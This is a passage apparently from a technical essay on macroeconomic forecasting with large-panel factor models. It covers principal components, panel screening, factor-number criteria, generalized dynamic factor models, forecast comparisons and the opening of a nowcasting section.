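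A second statistic in the article is more favourable. Stock and Watson regressed actual growth on a mixture of the two forecasts:

$$y^h_{t+h}=\theta\,\hat y^{h,DI}_{t+h|t}+(1-\theta)\,\hat y^{h,AR}_{t+h|t}+u_{t+h}.$$

If θ is zero, the factor forecast adds nothing to the autoregression. For industrial production at 12 months, the estimate of θ was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.13. For employment, where the gain in accuracy was small, it was still 0.63, with a standard error of 0.18. Both estimates are more than three standard errors above zero, which is good evidence that the factors contained information that the autoregression lacked.

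It is harder to show that the factor forecast was more accurate on its own. In this regression the estimate of θ is exactly 0.5 when the two forecasts have the same MSE, and the estimate for industrial production, 0.76, is two standard errors above that. This just passes the usual 5% threshold, while the other calculation falls short of it. The results for all four real targets favor the factor forecast, but the targets are closely related series over the same years, so the results are far from four independent confirmations. An average over 1970–98 also does not show when the gains occurred, and they did not last in later data.

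The forecasts use information that a forecaster would not have had at the time. The series came from a May 1999 database, and Stock and Watson acknowledge that real-time data would have given different results. A forecast dated January 1970 uses revised January figures for the whole panel, including some that agencies had not yet published in any form. Stock and Watson also chose how to transform each series after inspecting the data. It isn't obvious which model these advantages favour. Revision errors specific to one series should largely average out in a factor, while an autoregression is fully exposed to errors in its own series. But errors common to many series would not average out, and the factor model needs the whole panel to be available on time.

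The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of FRED-MD editions begins eight months after the experiment's data end, so it cannot be used to answer this question for these years.

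## Boivin and Ng's test of whether more series help

Stock and Watson's theory favours large panels because averaging over more series removes more noise. But it assumes that the correlation between errors stays weak as the panel grows, which may not hold in real panels. A forecaster usually starts with the headline series in each category, then adds their components and variants, such as the output of durable consumer goods alongside that of all consumer goods. The additions tend to be noisier, and their errors tend to be correlated with those of series already in the panel. Boivin and Ng (2006), in *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, showed that such additions can make the factors less useful for forecasting.

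### How extra series distort a factor

Adding series can worsen the factor estimate simply because the new series are noisy. Suppose 20 series load equally on one factor and have independent errors with variance 1. The error in their average has variance 1/20, or 0.05. Adding 20 more such series with an error variance of 4 raises this to (20 × 1 + 20 × 4)/40², or 0.0625, so the larger panel gives a worse estimate. The new series would have improved the estimate if their error variance had been below 3.

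Correlated errors do a different kind of damage. Take 20 varied series that each have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, as in the earlier one-factor example. Then add several series from the car industry, which respond to the common factor f in the same way but also share an industry shock g:

$$X_{it}=\sqrt{0.3}\,f_t+\sqrt{0.6}\,g_t+\sqrt{0.1}\,v_{it}.$$

Any two car series have a correlation of 0.9, so they are near-duplicates, but each still has a correlation of only 0.3 with each of the original 20 series. The table shows how the first principal component changes, using the true correlations.

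| Car series added to the original 20 | Squared correlation with common factor | Squared correlation with car-industry shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The first principal component gives more weight to series that move together, because this raises its variance. With 20 car series added, each of them gets 2.3 times the weight of an original series, and half of the "common" factor reflects the car industry.

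Using a second component fixes most of this problem. With 20 car series, a regression of the true factor on the first two components has an R² of 0.90, as high as before the car series were added. The forecaster then has to estimate an extra coefficient, and has to know that the second component is needed.

### The simulations

Boivin and Ng simulated each of 12,150 designs 1,000 times, mixing clean series with noisy ones and with series whose errors were correlated with those of the clean ones. They fitted a curve relating the accuracy of the estimated factors to the panel's make-up. Correlated series lowered accuracy, while noisy series raised it at first and then lowered it. Boivin and Ng put the threshold at around 22 noisy series, but on their fitted curve each additional noisy series lowers accuracy after about 11, and 22 is where the total benefit returns to zero. No design had more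 than 15 noisy series, so 22 is an extrapolation.

A second set of simulations had two factors and no correlation between errors. With 40 series, 20 informative about each factor, the estimates captured 94.4% of the variation in the true factors. Expanding the panel to 100 series raised this only to 95.5%, and adding 40 series of pure noise to the original 40 lowered it to 94.2%.

The same simulations show how forecasts can worsen under what Boivin and Ng call oversampling, where the panel has more information about one factor than another. The target depended only on the second factor. Boivin and Ng measured the squared gap between the feasible forecast and the ideal one, relative to the size of the ideal forecast. One component from the 20 series driven by the second factor gave a gap of 0.28. Adding 20 series driven by the first, dominant factor raised it to 1.07, which makes the forecast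 useless. Extracting two components from the 40 series lowered it to 0.30.

### Screening the 147 series

Boivin and Ng then turned to 147 monthly American series from 1959 to 1998, essentially Stock and Watson's complete panel. After they removed six factors, 115 of the series had errors with a correlation above 0.5 with those of at least one other series. The correlation between the errors of two stock-price series was 0.99. Some series also contained almost no information about the common factors. Three factors explained 80% of the variation in a purchasing managers' employment index but only 1% of the variation in utilities' output.

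They tried several remedies:

- **Dropping series.** For each series, drop the one whose error is most correlated with its own, which leaves 71 series. Dropping the second most correlated as well leaves 33.
- **Weighting series.** Keep all 147, but weight each by the inverse of its error variance, or by the inverse of its average absolute error covariance with the whole panel.
- **Splitting the panel.** Extract factors separately from 60 real series, 46 nominal series (interest rates, exchange rates, money and prices) and 41 volatile series such as housing starts, orders and stock prices.

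The forecasts are for growth 12 months ahead, evaluated over 1971–97 on revised data. The benchmark is an AR(4). Boivin and Ng used the BIC to choose the number of factors, which was usually two. The table gives errors relative to the benchmark. Boivin and Ng don't say whether these are ratios of MSE or RMSE, but they are probably MSE ratios, because the values are close to Stock and Watson's relative MSEs.

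| Factors from | Industrial production | Personal income | Sales | Employment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 147 series | 0.632 | 0.906 | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.759 |
| 33 series, screened on the whole sample | 0.615 | 0.835 | 0.576 | 0.867 | 0.723 |
| 33 series, screened on data to date | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.640 | 0.853 | 0.752 |
| 147, weighted by error variance | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.569 | 0.618 | 0.656 |
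| 147, weighted by error covariance | 0.594 | 0.921 | 0.564 | 0.797 | 0.719 |
| 60 real series | 1.009 | 1.008 | 1.012 | 0.983 | 1.003 |
| 46 nominal series | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.632 |

The 33 screened series did slightly better than all 147 for every target. However, this screening used errors from the whole sample, which forecasters would not have had at the time. When Boivin and Ng repeated the screening at each date with only the data to that point, the forecasts of industrial production and sales became worse than the full panel's, and the average was about the same. The whole-sample result was also sensitive to the number of factors removed before calculating the errors. Its average ratio rose from 0.723 to 0.937 when they removed three factors instead of six. So the evidence supports the claim that 33 series can do about as well as 147, but not that dropping correlated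 series improves forecasts of output.

The evidence is stronger for the 46 nominal series, which beat the full panel for all four targets, and by a wide margin for employment. This result and the failure of the 60 real series to add anything both fit Stock and Watson's finding that the second factor was the useful one. In a panel dominated by real series, the nominal information appears in lower-ranked factors. But Boivin and Ng divided the panel after looking at how well the factors fitted each series over the whole period, so hindsight may have helped here too. The nominal factors also forecast prices worse than the AR(4) did, with an average ratio of 1.045, so the best panel depends on the target.

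Weighting series looks more reliable than dropping them. When each of the 147 series was forecast in turn, weighting by error covariance beat the unweighted panel about 65% of the time. Boivin and Ng give no standard errors for these comparisons, and I would not read much into a difference as small as 0.72 against 0.76. Later work that pooled forty-six studies found that pre-selecting series did not help forecasts of output.

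### Choosing the number of factors

In the car example, one component was a poor estimate and two were enough, so the composition of the panel and the number of factors are linked. The standard way to choose the number comes from Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*. One estimates the model with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to some maximum, and picks the k that minimises

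$$IC(k)=\ln V(k)+k\left(\frac{N+T}{NT}\right)\ln(\min(N,T)).$$

V(k) is the average squared residual after fitting k factors. It falls with every added factor, real or not, so the second term adds a fixed penalty for each one. The fraction (N + T)/(NT) is roughly the number of parameters that a factor adds (N loadings and T factor values) divided by the number of observations. The logarithm makes the penalty shrink more slowly than the gain from fitting noise as N and T grow.

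Bai and Ng prove that a criterion finds the right number of factors as N and T grow if its penalty meets two conditions. The penalty per factor must shrink to zero, because otherwise it could exclude a real factor. It must also grow without bound when multiplied by min(N, T), because a spurious factor can reduce V by an amount of order 1/min(N, T). The usual Akaike criterion, with a penalty proportional to 2/T, fails the second condition. In simulations with five true factors, 100 series and 100 dates, it chose eight factors every time, the maximum allowed, while the criterion above averaged 5.00. With 40 dates, the criterion above averaged 4.68, and when the error variance also doubled at every second date, it averaged 3.37.

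For a realistic case, take the June 2026 edition of FRED-MD. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) uses a version with no gaps that has 119 series and 789 months. The penalty per factor is

$$\frac{119+789}{119\times 789}\times\ln 119\approx 0.0097\times 4.78\approx 0.046.$$

An extra factor must therefore reduce the unexplained variance by about 4.5%. If four factors leave 65% of the panel's variance unexplained, a fifth needs an eigenvalue of at least 3.5. Six near-duplicate series whose errors have correlations of 0.9 with one another would produce an eigenvalue of about 3.6, so the criterion would count them as a factor.

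Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, avoid the penalty altogether. They order the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and choose the k that maximises

$$ER(k)=\frac{\mu_k}{\mu_{k+1}}.$$

Only the eigenvalues of true factors keep growing with N, so in a large enough panel the biggest proportional drop from one eigenvalue to the next comes right after the last true factor. A companion criterion, the growth ratio, applies the same idea to the growth rates of the unexplained variance.

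The two approaches can disagree even when both are applied correctly. Suppose the 119 series have eigenvalues of 20, 8, 7, 6 and 3, followed by a slow decline. The biggest proportional drop is from 20 to 8, so the ratio test gives one factor. The Bai–Ng criterion gives four, because the fourth eigenvalue is above its threshold and the fifth is not. Theory doesn't settle the number of factors, since doubling the penalty would also satisfy Bai and Ng's two conditions but might change the answer in an actual panel. Hallin and Liška proposed a version in 2007 that tunes the penalty to the data.

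Estimates of the number of factors differ by this much on real panels too. For Stock and Watson's panel of 132 series over 1960–2003, *Dimensionality determination* (2016) reports one factor from two ratio-type methods, four from a BIC, nine from Stock and Watson using the Bai–Ng approach, and ten from its own method. On FRED-MD, McCracken and Ng found eight factors. *Robust Factor Number Specification for Large-dimensional Elliptical Factor Model* (2018) favors four, and points to simulations in which the Bai–Ng criteria did badly when errors were correlated across series and over time. Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, finds a similar weakness in methods that compare the panel's eigenvalues with those of randomly shuffled data. These methods can miss weaker factors when one factor is much stronger than the rest or when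 extreme values are common. Estimates can also agree, as in *A Korean Macroeconomic Database for Data-Rich Policy Analysis and U.S.--Korea Dependence* (2025), where both of Ahn and Horenstein's criteria give four factors for any maximum number of factors between 8 and 30.

It's not clear how much this matters for forecasting. In Boivin and Ng's second set of simulations, using too few factors reduced accuracy much more than using too many. Barigozzi and Hallin are more worried about overestimating the number, citing Barigozzi and Cho's 2020 result that doing so can compromise the consistency of principal components. In any case, the number of factors in the panel isn't necessarily the number that helps predict a particular target.

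### Differencing and the factors

The factors also depend on how the forecaster makes each series stationary. The unemployment rate enters Boivin and Ng's panel as a level, but enters FRED-MD as a monthly change. Differencing can hide a slow-moving factor. Suppose a series is the sum of a common cycle, with variance 1 and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.95, and independent noise with variance 0.25. The cycle accounts for 80% of the variance of the level. The monthly change in the cycle has variance 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1, while the change in the noise has variance 0.5, so the cycle accounts for only 17% of the variance of the monthly change. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) proves a related result for panels whose factors differ in persistence. If the forecaster differences the whole panel as much as the most persistent factor requires, the Bai–Ng criterion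 cannot reliably find all the factors.

Leaving trends in the data is no better. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2022, revised August 2026), Hamilton, Ma and Xi simulated 50 random walks and 50 series of pure noise, all independent. The series had no common factors, but with 100 dates the first three components appeared to explain 38% of the variance, and the Bai–Ng criterion indicated at least two factors in every sample.

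Their solution is to treat every series in the same way. For monthly data, they regress each series on a constant and on 12 consecutive values, the latest of them two years old:

$$y_{it}=k_i+\alpha_{i1}y_{i,t-24}+\dots+\alpha_{i,12}y_{i,t-35}+c_{it}.$$

They then extract principal components from the residuals $c_{it}$, which are two-year forecast errors. For a random walk, the residual is approximately the sum of the last 24 monthly shocks, which is stationary. For a purchasing managers' index, which is almost impossible to predict two years ahead, the residual is nearly the index itself. The forecaster doesn't have to decide which series have trends, but still chooses whether to take logarithms.

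The drawback is that two-year errors overlap and so are persistent, which can create spurious factors in short samples. In the same simulation, the criterion correctly indicated no factors in 3% of samples with 400 months, 79% with 600 and all of them with 800. With one-month errors, it was correct in every sample with only 100 months, but these errors are more exposed to outliers.

On FRED-MD, the first component of the two-year errors is a much cleaner business-cycle index than the conventional first factor. Over 1967–2014, 98% of officially dated recession months fell within its downturns, compared with 65% for McCracken and Ng's factor. Agreement on expansions was lower, at 65% for the component and 51% for the factor. The method also handles the pandemic better. McCracken and Ng's rule classifies 40 of 126 series as outliers in April 2020, while only two of the two-year errors are outliers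 by the same threshold.

The forecasting results are less impressive. Hamilton and colleagues added six lags of one factor at a time to an AR(6) for industrial production. These are the relative MSEs at six months:

| Evaluation period | First factor, conventional | First factor, two-year errors | Second factor, conventional | Second factor, two-year errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
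| 1997–2014 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 2015–24 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.94 |

Neither method is consistently better. At 12 months, the conventional second factor had a ratio of 0.49 in 1970–96, against 0.87 for the second factor from two-year errors, but in 1997–2014 the ratios were 1.26 and 1.11. All these tests use revised data. For the first two periods, Hamilton and colleagues also estimated both sets of factors from the full 2015 edition of the panel, so even the forecasts for 1970 use factors that reflect later data.

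## The generalized dynamic factor model of Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Reichlin

Principal components use only the correlations between series in the same month. If one series tends to follow another by a month or two, the correlations across months also contain information about the factors. In *The generalized dynamic-factor model*, Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2000) proposed a way to use this information. Their model combines the lagged loadings of Geweke, Sargent and Sims with the weak correlation among idiosyncratic components that Chamberlain and Rothschild allowed. They used the model to build a coincident index for the European Union, defined as the common component of real GDP. The original estimator was good at describing the past but unsuitable for forecasting, so they published a second one in 2005.

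### What the static form can miss

Suppose that a single unpredictable shock $f_t$ reaches half of the series this month and the other half next month:

$$X_{it}=f_t+e_{it}\quad (i\le N/2),\qquad X_{it}=f_{t-1}+e_{it}\quad (i>N/2).$$

There is one dynamic factor, but $f_t$ and $f_{t-1}$ are uncorrelated, so the static form needs two factors, and principal components estimate each from only half the panel. With 20 series and errors of variance 1, averaging ten series gives an error variance of 1/10. A forecaster who first aligned the late series with the early ones could average all 20 and halve the error variance to 1/20.

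In other cases no finite number of static factors is enough. Suppose the shock fades at a different rate in each series:

$$X_{it}=\frac{c_i}{1-a_iL}f_t+e_{it}=c_i\left(f_t+a_if_{t-1}+a_i^2f_{t-2}+\dots\right)+e_{it}.$$

If $a_i$ takes three values across the panel, three static factors suffice, one for each rate. If every series has its own rate, the number of static factors grows without limit as series are added. This is an ordinary case, since each common component is a first-order autoregression.

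It matters more when the rates are further apart. With positive $c_i$, the common components of two series with rates of 0.7 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.97, so one static factor represents both almost perfectly. With rates of −0.8 and 0.8, the correlation is 0.22. Forni, Giovannelli and colleagues (2018) note in *Dynamic Factor Model with infinite-dimensional factor space* that when the rates are close, a model with one static factor could forecast better than the correct model.

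### Estimation in the frequency domain

The 2000 method lines up the series by using the spectral density matrix to find how far each lags behind the others. One can describe a stationary series as a sum of waves of different lengths, and its spectral density shows how much of its variance comes from waves of each length. The matrix contains the spectral density of every series and also shows, for each wavelength, how closely any two series move together and how far one trails the other.

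The calculation starts from the sample covariance matrices $\Gamma_k$ between $X_t$ and $X_{t-k}$, for lags up to some maximum M:

$$\Sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_{k=-M}^{M}w_k\,\Gamma_k\,e^{-ik\theta}.$$

In the exponents, i is the square root of −1. A wave of frequency θ takes 2π/θ months to complete a cycle, and the weights $w_k=1-|k|/(M+1)$ reduce the influence of long lags. If M is zero, the matrix is the same at every frequency, and the method reduces to ordinary principal components.

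At each frequency, the forecaster then takes the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their entries are complex numbers, which contain both a weight and a time shift. In the example with early and late series, the leading eigenvector at frequency θ is

$$p(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(1,\dots,1,\;e^{i\theta},\dots,e^{i\theta}\right),$$

where $e^{i\theta}$ represents a shift of one month. An inverse Fourier transform turns the eigenvectors for all frequencies into a filter, which is a set of weights on the series at different dates:

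$$p(L)=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}p_kL^k,\qquad p_k=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}p(\theta)e^{ik\theta}\,d\theta.$$

In the example, this gives

$$p(L)X_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left(\sum_{i\le N/2}X_{it}+\sum_{i>N/2}X_{i,t+1}\right).$$

This is the first dynamic principal component, and it is the same average that a forecaster who knew the delays would take. Projecting each series on the past, present and future values of the q dynamic principal components gives its common component.

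The filter is two-sided, meaning it uses both earlier and later data. The late series respond to this month's shock only next month, so the formula needs $X_{i,t+1}$. That value is available in the middle of the sample but not in the last month, T. Dropping the missing terms leaves only half the series, which removes the filter's advantage over principal components. With longer or more varied delays, the filter may need several future months. The estimates are then worst for the most recent months, which usually matter most for a forecast.

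The forecaster also has to choose q. Hallin and Liška's 2007 criterion works like Bai and Ng's, but uses the variance left unexplained across all frequencies. The forecaster applies it to growing subsets of the series with penalties of different sizes, then picks a penalty for which the chosen q is stable as the subset grows. *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak* notes that the result depends on the arbitrary order of the series, and recommends averaging over several random orders.

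### A one-sided estimator

The lack of future data makes the estimated common component less accurate at the end of the sample, but it has little effect on that component's estimated covariances, which are averages over the whole sample. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2003) used this fact to build a one-sided estimator in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, the working paper for the 2005 article.

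Their method first splits the spectral density matrix into a common part, formed from the q leading eigenvectors, and an idiosyncratic part, formed from the others. The inverse Fourier transform of each part then gives the covariance matrices at each lag $k$, $\Gamma^{\chi}_k$ for the common components and $\Gamma^{e}_k$ for the idiosyncratic ones.

The next step is to find averages of the current month's data that contain as little idiosyncratic variance as possible. For a set of weights z, the problem is

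$$\max_z\; z'\Gamma^{\chi}_0z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z'\Gamma^{e}_0z=1.$$

The solutions satisfy the generalized eigenvalue equation

$$\Gamma^{\chi}_0z=\nu\,\Gamma^{e}_0z,$$

where ν is the ratio of common to idiosyncratic variance in the average. The r solutions with the largest ν form the columns of a matrix Z, and the averages $Z'X_t$ are the generalized principal components. The forecast of the common components is their projection on these averages:

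$$\hat\chi_{T+h|T}=\Gamma^{\chi}_hZ\left(Z'\Gamma_0Z\right)^{-1}Z'X_T.$$

The one-sided estimator uses no data after T, the last period in the sample. Information about leads and lags enters through the covariance matrices instead of through a filter. A separate small model forecasts each idiosyncratic component, and this forecast is added to that of the common component to forecast the series.

The generalized eigenvalue problem gives less weight to noisy series. With one factor and uncorrelated errors, the best weight on series i is proportional to $\lambda_i/\sigma_i^2$, its loading divided by its error variance. In the earlier panel of 20 series with an error variance of 1 and 20 with a variance of 4, adding the noisy series to a plain average raised the average's error variance from 0.05 to 0.0625. With the best weights, adding them lowers the variance to 1/(20/1 + 20/4), or 0.04. When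 the errors are uncorrelated, the method amounts to dividing each series by its idiosyncratic standard deviation rather than its total standard deviation and then extracting ordinary principal components.

In practice, Forni and colleagues set every covariance between different idiosyncratic components to zero. A panel of 200 series has 19,900 such covariances, and sampling error makes some of the estimates large when the true value is zero. In their simulations, this improved the forecasts when N was large relative to T, even where some of the true covariances were not zero.

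The simulations also compared the new estimator with ordinary principal components. The table shows average squared errors relative to the variance of the common components, for 100 series and 100 dates. The forecasts are one step ahead.

| Simulated panel | Forecast, generalized | Forecast, ordinary | Past values, generalized | Past values, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, all series respond at once | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
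| Two factors, responses spread over four periods | 0.355 | 0.378 | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| One factor, three groups one period apart, unequal noise | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.083 | 0.184 |
| One factor, three groups one period apart, equal noise | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.090 | 0.159 |

The new estimator recovered the past values of the common components much better when the series responded at different times, but its forecasts were only slightly better. One reason is that neither method can predict the next shock. In the first panel, that shock accounts for 75% of the factor's variance, so even a perfect estimator would score about 0.75, where lower is better. The gain was larger in small panels. With 20 series and 100 dates, the new estimator's forecasts for the third panel scored 0.45, against 0.50 for the other method. These simulations also treated the numbers of dynamic and static factors as known, whereas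 real forecasters have to estimate them.

### Allowing an infinite-dimensional factor space

The 2005 estimator still requires a finite number of static factors. Forni, Hallin, Lippi and Zaffaroni removed that requirement in papers published in 2015 and 2017. Because a few shocks drive many common components, their method can recover the shocks from a small group of those components.

A case with one shock and two series shows how this works. Suppose that

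$$\chi_{1t}=f_t+0.5f_{t-1},\qquad \chi_{2t}=f_t-0.5f_{t-1}.$$

The average of the two is exactly $f_t$. Last month's shock is therefore the average of last month's two values, and

$$\chi_{1t}=f_t+0.25\left(\chi_{1,t-1}+\chi_{2,t-1}\right).$$

So a VAR with one lag describes the pair exactly, whereas an autoregression for either component alone would need infinitely many lags. Anderson and Deistler proved in 2008 that almost any group with more components than shocks is also described exactly by a VAR with finitely many lags, even if the whole panel has no finite static form.

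The estimation starts with the same frequency-domain steps, which give the covariances of the common components. The forecaster then divides the series into groups of q + 1 and uses these covariances to fit a small VAR to each group. Together, the VARs form a system $A(L)\chi_t=Rf_t$. Applying the same lags to the observed data gives

$$A(L)X_t=Rf_t+A(L)e_t,$$

which is a static factor model with only q factors, so ordinary principal components can estimate the shocks. Inverting the VARs shows how each common component responds to current and past shocks, $\chi_t=B_0f_t+B_1f_{t-1}+\dots$, and the forecast is

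$$\hat\chi_{T+h|T}=B_hf_T+B_{h+1}f_{T-1}+\dots$$

An autoregressive forecast of each idiosyncratic component completes the forecast.

The division into groups is arbitrary, but in practice it affects the results because the estimated common components still contain some noise. Forni and colleagues therefore average the forecasts over 100 random orderings of the series. They also summarise earlier simulations in which the method forecast far better than principal components when the factor space was infinite-dimensional, and slightly better when it was finite-dimensional. There is no test of which case a real panel belongs to, so the choice between the methods has to rest on forecasting performance.

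### Weak factors and the theoretical case for dynamic models

*The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak*, by Barigozzi and Hallin, argues that the dynamic model is preferable in principle. The argument is easiest to follow in a panel with one leading series:

$$X_{1t}=f_t+e_{1t},\qquad X_{it}=f_{t-1}+e_{it}\quad (i\ge 2).$$

An average over the series in month t recovers $f_{t-1}$, which is the only static factor. The leading series responds to $f_t$, which is uncorrelated with $f_{t-1}$, so the static model counts this response as idiosyncratic. The dynamic model counts it as common because the rest of the panel responds to the same shock a month later. Gersing, Rust and Deistler therefore divide each series into three parts:

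$$X_{it}=\chi^{stat}_{it}+\chi^{weak}_{it}+e_{it}.$$

The dynamic common component is the sum of the first two terms, and the weak component is the part of that sum that the static model leaves out. Here the weak component is very useful, because $f_t$ will move all the other series next month. If all the variances are 1, forecasting a lagging series' next value from the static factor and the series' own past gives a mean squared error of 2. Knowing $f_t$ would reduce this to 1.

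Barigozzi and Hallin prove that the best forecast from the dynamic components has an expected squared error no larger than that of the best forecast from the static ones. But the proof assumes the components are known up to the forecast date. In this example, the forecaster can't observe $f_t$ until the other series respond to it next month. The only evidence on $f_t$ this month is $X_{1t}$, half of whose variance is noise, and the best forecast from $X_{1t}$ has a mean squared error of 1.5. The achievable gain can therefore be smaller than the theorem implies, even if the model is estimated without error.

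They also point out that, in theory, adding separate forecasts of the common and idiosyncratic components is optimal in the dynamic model, where the two are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, but not necessarily in the static model, which may guarantee only that they are uncorrelated in the same month. Stock and Watson's direct regression largely avoids this problem because it predicts the target in one step.

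"Weak factor" can also mean, as discussed earlier, a factor whose eigenvalue grows more slowly than N. Barigozzi and Hallin think that such factors don't arise unless the panel has a block structure. Without one, the order of the series is arbitrary, so on average each added series should contribute equally to the eigenvalue, which then grows either in proportion to N or not at all. As evidence, they added 126 FRED-MD series for 1959–2024 in 100 random orders and found that the eight largest eigenvalues all grew roughly linearly.

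This evidence is weaker than it looks, because random ordering would produce much the same result in any panel. If a housing factor affects only 10 of 126 series, a random half of the panel will contain about five of those 10. The evidence doesn't show how the eigenvalue would grow if a forecaster added another 126 series, which might include no housing data. Barigozzi and Hallin's practical advice is more persuasive. A factor that the forecaster fails to detect ends up in the idiosyncratic components, so it does little harm as long as the forecaster models those components instead of discarding them.

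### Head-to-head tests

Early comparisons of the 2005 estimator with ordinary principal components gave conflicting results. Boivin and Ng (2005), in *Understanding and Comparing Factor-Based Forecasts*, studied five methods and found little difference in accuracy when the data-generating process was simple and its dynamics were known. In more realistic settings, the most accurate method was one that forecast the series directly and left the factors' dynamics unspecified, as Stock and Watson's does. They attribute its accuracy to its imposing fewer restrictions and requiring fewer auxiliary parameters to be estimated. Stock and Watson's method also generally did better on US data.

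D'Agostino and Giannone (2012), in *Comparing Alternative Predictors Based on Large-Panel Factor Models*, partly overturned this result. They changed one feature of the method at a time and found that the dynamic restrictions did not harm the forecasts, and that weighting the series by their idiosyncratic variance did not significantly improve them. The two methods were about equally accurate on US data and their forecasts were highly collinear, which is understandable because both use weighted averages of the same current data.

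European results were more favourable to the 2005 estimator. According to Forni and colleagues, Schumacher found in 2007 that it forecast German GDP more accurately, and den Reijer got a similar result for the Netherlands in 2005. The estimator also had an advantage in the analysis that pooled forty-six studies.

The 2018 comparison by Forni, Giovannelli, Lippi and Soccorsi added the infinite-dimensional model and the financial crisis. It used 115 monthly US series from January 1959 to August 2014, in revised form. Forni and Lippi had helped to develop both generalized methods, but the team chose the settings for each method on data up to January 1985, before the evaluation period. They re-estimated every model each month on the latest ten years of data. The benchmark was an autoregression with up to 13 lags, chosen by the BIC. These are the relative MSEs for growth in industrial production:

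| Method | 1985–2007, 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1985–2014, 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-dimensional model | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Generalized principal components | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Principal components, five factors | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Principal components, six factors | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

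The earlier period ends in November 2007, just before the recession. In that period, only the infinite-dimensional model clearly outperformed the autoregression. Its gains at six and 12 months were significant at the 1% level, while those of generalized principal components were not significant at any horizon. Small gains are not surprising, because the evaluation starts around the time when factor forecasts lost much of their advantage over autoregressions.

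The advantage of the infinite-dimensional model over principal components is less certain. The Diebold–Mariano tests gave p-values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.07 at the three horizons. These tests appear to be one-sided, since the p-value for principal components against the autoregression at 24 months was 0.91 even though principal components had a 14% higher MSE. Two-sided tests would double the three small p-values and put them all above the usual 5% threshold.

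How the 2005 estimator compares with ordinary principal components depends on how many factors the latter uses. The data before 1985 favoured six, but Forni and colleagues also report results with five because that version did better in the evaluation period. With five factors, ordinary principal components were slightly more accurate than the generalized estimator at six and 12 months over the full period. With six factors, the number the generalized estimator also used, they were less accurate in all six comparisons. This suggests that the generalized estimator's weights helped, although the six comparisons overlap.

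The crisis reversed the ranking. Principal components had been worse than the autoregression until November 2007, so their whole gain at six and 12 months over the full period came from the last seven years. In a test of local performance, which averages over 61 months at a time, both static methods did significantly better during the crisis than the autoregression and the infinite-dimensional model, and the infinite-dimensional model did significantly worse than the autoregression. Forni and colleagues attribute this to its heavier dependence on stable means and covariances, which changed abruptly in the recession. The earlier ranking began to return afterwards.

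Barigozzi and Hallin cite this comparison as evidence that the dynamic model forecasts better than the static one. For industrial production, the results support that claim before the crisis but not over the full period.

Forni and colleagues also forecast the other series in the panel. They left out 23 series for which the autoregression beat every factor model by at least 10% at some horizon, which biases the results in favor of the factor models. For the remaining 92 series at 12 months, the median relative MSE over the full period was 0.98 for the infinite-dimensional model, 1.02 for generalized principal components and 1.07 for ordinary ones. The infinite-dimensional model was also the safest choice, with a ratio above 1.14 in the worst 5% of cases, compared with 1.26 and 1.61 for the other two. But its largest gains were smaller, with a ratio below 0.84 in the best 5% of cases, compared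 with 0.67 for both static methods.

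## Giannone, Reichlin and Small's nowcasting model and the Kalman filter

Most of the tests described so far use panels in which every series runs up to the forecast date. A forecaster estimating current American growth on 20 February has a much more uneven panel. The Philadelphia Fed's business survey may already cover February, but the employment and industrial production data stop at January, the trade data at December and the GDP data at the fourth quarter. The first GDP estimate for the current quarter won't appear until the last week of April.

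Forecasters used to estimate current-quarter GDP growth with bridge equations, which are small regressions of quarterly growth on one or a few monthly indicators. In *Nowcasting* (2007, in print 2008), Giannone, Reichlin and Small replaced the few indicators with factors from about 200 monthly series. Their model updates the factors after every data release, giving a new estimate of current-quarter growth, or nowcast.

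### The model in state-space form

A state-space model has one equation for the observed data and another for the unobserved variables behind them:

$$X_t=\Lambda F_t+e_t,\qquad F_t=AF_{t-1}+Bu_t.$$

The first equation is the static form of the factor model, and the second is the factors' vector autoregression, whose q shocks, $u_t$, each have variance 1. In the model, the idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated across series and over time, and each has its own variance, $\sigma_i^2$.

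A third equation links the factors to GDP growth in the quarter that ends in month t:

$$\hat y_t=\alpha+\beta'\hat F_t.$$

This is still a bridge equation, but with factors in place of individual indicators. It assumes that GDP growth is related to the panel only through the factors. A strong month for car production therefore raises the nowcast only to the extent that it raises the estimated factors.

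### The Kalman filter, one release at a time

Suppose there is one factor. Before a release, the estimate of this month's factor is 0, with an error variance of 1. The next series to arrive has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 4. The model predicts 0 for it, and the published figure is 2.

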